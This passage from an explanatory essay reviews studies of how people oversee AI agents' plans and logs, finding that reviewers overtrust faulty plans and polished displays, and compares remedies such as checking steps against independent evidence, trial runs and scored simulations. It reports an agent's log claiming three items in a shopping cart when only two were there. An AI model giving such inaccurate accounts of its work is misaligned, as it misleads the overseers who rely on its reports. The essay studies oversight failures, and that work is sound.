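These figures somewhat overstate people's mistakes because the researchers counted a plan as faulty if it fell short of the ideal, even when the agent could still succeed with it. Without human help, the agent completed a credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite its faulty plan, so people had some reason to trust that plan.

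The currency task is better evidence. It required two transactions. The plan combined them in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, a rule that a tutorial had explained to the participants. The agent never completed the task when the plan was left unedited, yet only 11% of one group and 20% of another distrusted the plan.

Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made the three correct plans worse on average. For example, the agent set an alarm correctly for 95% and 89% of the people in the two groups that couldn't edit its plan, and for 75% and 82% in the two that could. Perhaps people who are asked to review a plan feel they should change something.

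GPT-3.5 is very old for an AI model, and current agents make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so the experiment is better evidence of how people read plans than of how often plans are wrong. Better agents also take on longer tasks, so reviewers have much more to read.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. In one case, a participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. In the next study, people who had accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

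For the last study, the researchers designed a clearer display that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy was about the same (77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display). When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were also more confident in it (4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.6). As with the refined pictures of the hospital room, better presentation seems to have raised confidence more than understanding.

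The display may have encouraged this by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, even if that record was wrong. But with only 12 participants, the results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain.

### Comparing the remedies

The best-supported remedy is to check individual steps against something the AI did not write. The participant who believed the log, for example, could have looked in the cart. In He and colleagues' experiment, the agent often chose a holiday itinerary that didn't match the request. It completed this task correctly 22% or 23% of the time when people checked each action, compared with 3% to 6% when they let it run, so most attempts failed even with checking.

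Some faults can be found only by testing for them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an AI agent made by Lovable, a company whose software builds apps. The agent wrote an access check that let in the people it should have kept out, and nobody noticed before the fault had reached more than 170 apps. In screenshots, such an app would look the same as a safe one, but a reviewer could find the fault by trying to get in without permission. Someone reviewing an AI-generated plan of a park could similarly measure the soil depth or ask a nursery whether it can supply the trees.

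Reviewers can't check everything. If one step out of 40 is wrong, checking ten at random gives only a 25% chance of finding it. Reviewers should begin with the steps where a mistake would ruin the plan, such as working out how many columns the roof needs.

The evidence on asking how a plan could fail is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong were less likely to rely on it too much. However, the most effective methods also tended to annoy them.

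In an experiment, Ghosh and colleagues gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the work, some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about how changing the plan would change the result, some answered both kinds, and some answered neither. People who had considered the assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who had answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed clearly from the people who had answered no questions.

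When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate judgments, which contradicts the simpler comparison. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. Asking "what if" isn't quite the same as asking how a plan could fail, so the experiment doesn't rule out that remedy. It does suggest that the wording of the question matters, and that reviewers' opinions of the questions don't reliably show which ones work.

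The evidence for showing reviewers the strongest rival plan is less direct. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which explaining why an AI chose one option over a plausible alternative reduced overreliance. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people also wanted to know about routes the agent had not taken. But neither experiment tested a complete rival plan.

A rival plan is useful only if it is strong enough to show what reviewers would lose by choosing the favourite, and doesn't share the favourite's faults. If the same software produces two bridge designs from one faulty survey, comparing them won't reveal the problem. A council could ask a second team to do its own survey and prepare the rival from that, though this would cost more. Even then, comparing the plans side by side can make small differences seem important.

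Trying a reversible part of the plan first produces evidence about the real result. None of these experiments tested this approach on plans made by AI, but the earlier calculation shows why it could help. When a reviewer chooses the proposal that looks best out of a hundred and the presentation error is large, the winner still has roughly a 10% chance of being worse than an average proposal. A few months with temporary planters might reveal this even if studying the picture for longer doesn't. Similarly, a company could let an agent that manages bookings make one refundable booking before it makes forty.

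A trial can miss the same faults as a depiction if people judge both in the same way. If the vault's owner tries out the AI for a week but checks only the camera footage, the owner will not detect a fake diamond. The owner would have to open the vault and test the stone. A short trial also will not reveal faults that appear only at full scale, such as a traffic jam that forms when a city closes twenty streets at once.

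### Simulations that people can score

AI simulations can improve judgment when people check them against outcomes, as weather forecasters do. AI models now produce some of the most accurate weather forecasts. Forecasters know this because they compare the predictions with the actual weather every day in thousands of places, not because the maps look convincing.

These records also show how large the errors usually are, which the reviewer of a hundred proposals had to guess. If the presentation error has a standard deviation of 1, the reviewer should expect the winner's true quality to be half its score, but if the standard deviation is 2, the reviewer should expect only a fifth. A forecaster can look up how far off a model's five-day forecasts have usually been and decide how seriously to take an unusual one. Forecasters can also pick the model that did best on last year's weather and test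 it on this year's, so a model that was merely lucky will soon lose its lead.

Planners get few results to learn from, because a city may rebuild a square only once in thirty years. A new café or a recession can also change how many people use the square. *Generative AI in urban science and practice* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the value of these tools depends on honest evaluation and on validating them in context.

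Some parts of a planning simulation are easier to score because a city can measure traffic, wind, shade and rainwater within a year or so of finishing a project. Researchers could also test a simulation on streets that cities have already changed, but they would have to make sure the results were not in the AI's training data. Otherwise, the AI could repeat what happened instead of predicting it.

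A simulation that has been accurate on one question may still be wrong on another. It may predict the wind around a tower very accurately but be badly wrong about how many people will want to sit outside. A council would need to score these predictions separately, by measuring the wind and counting the people on the benches.
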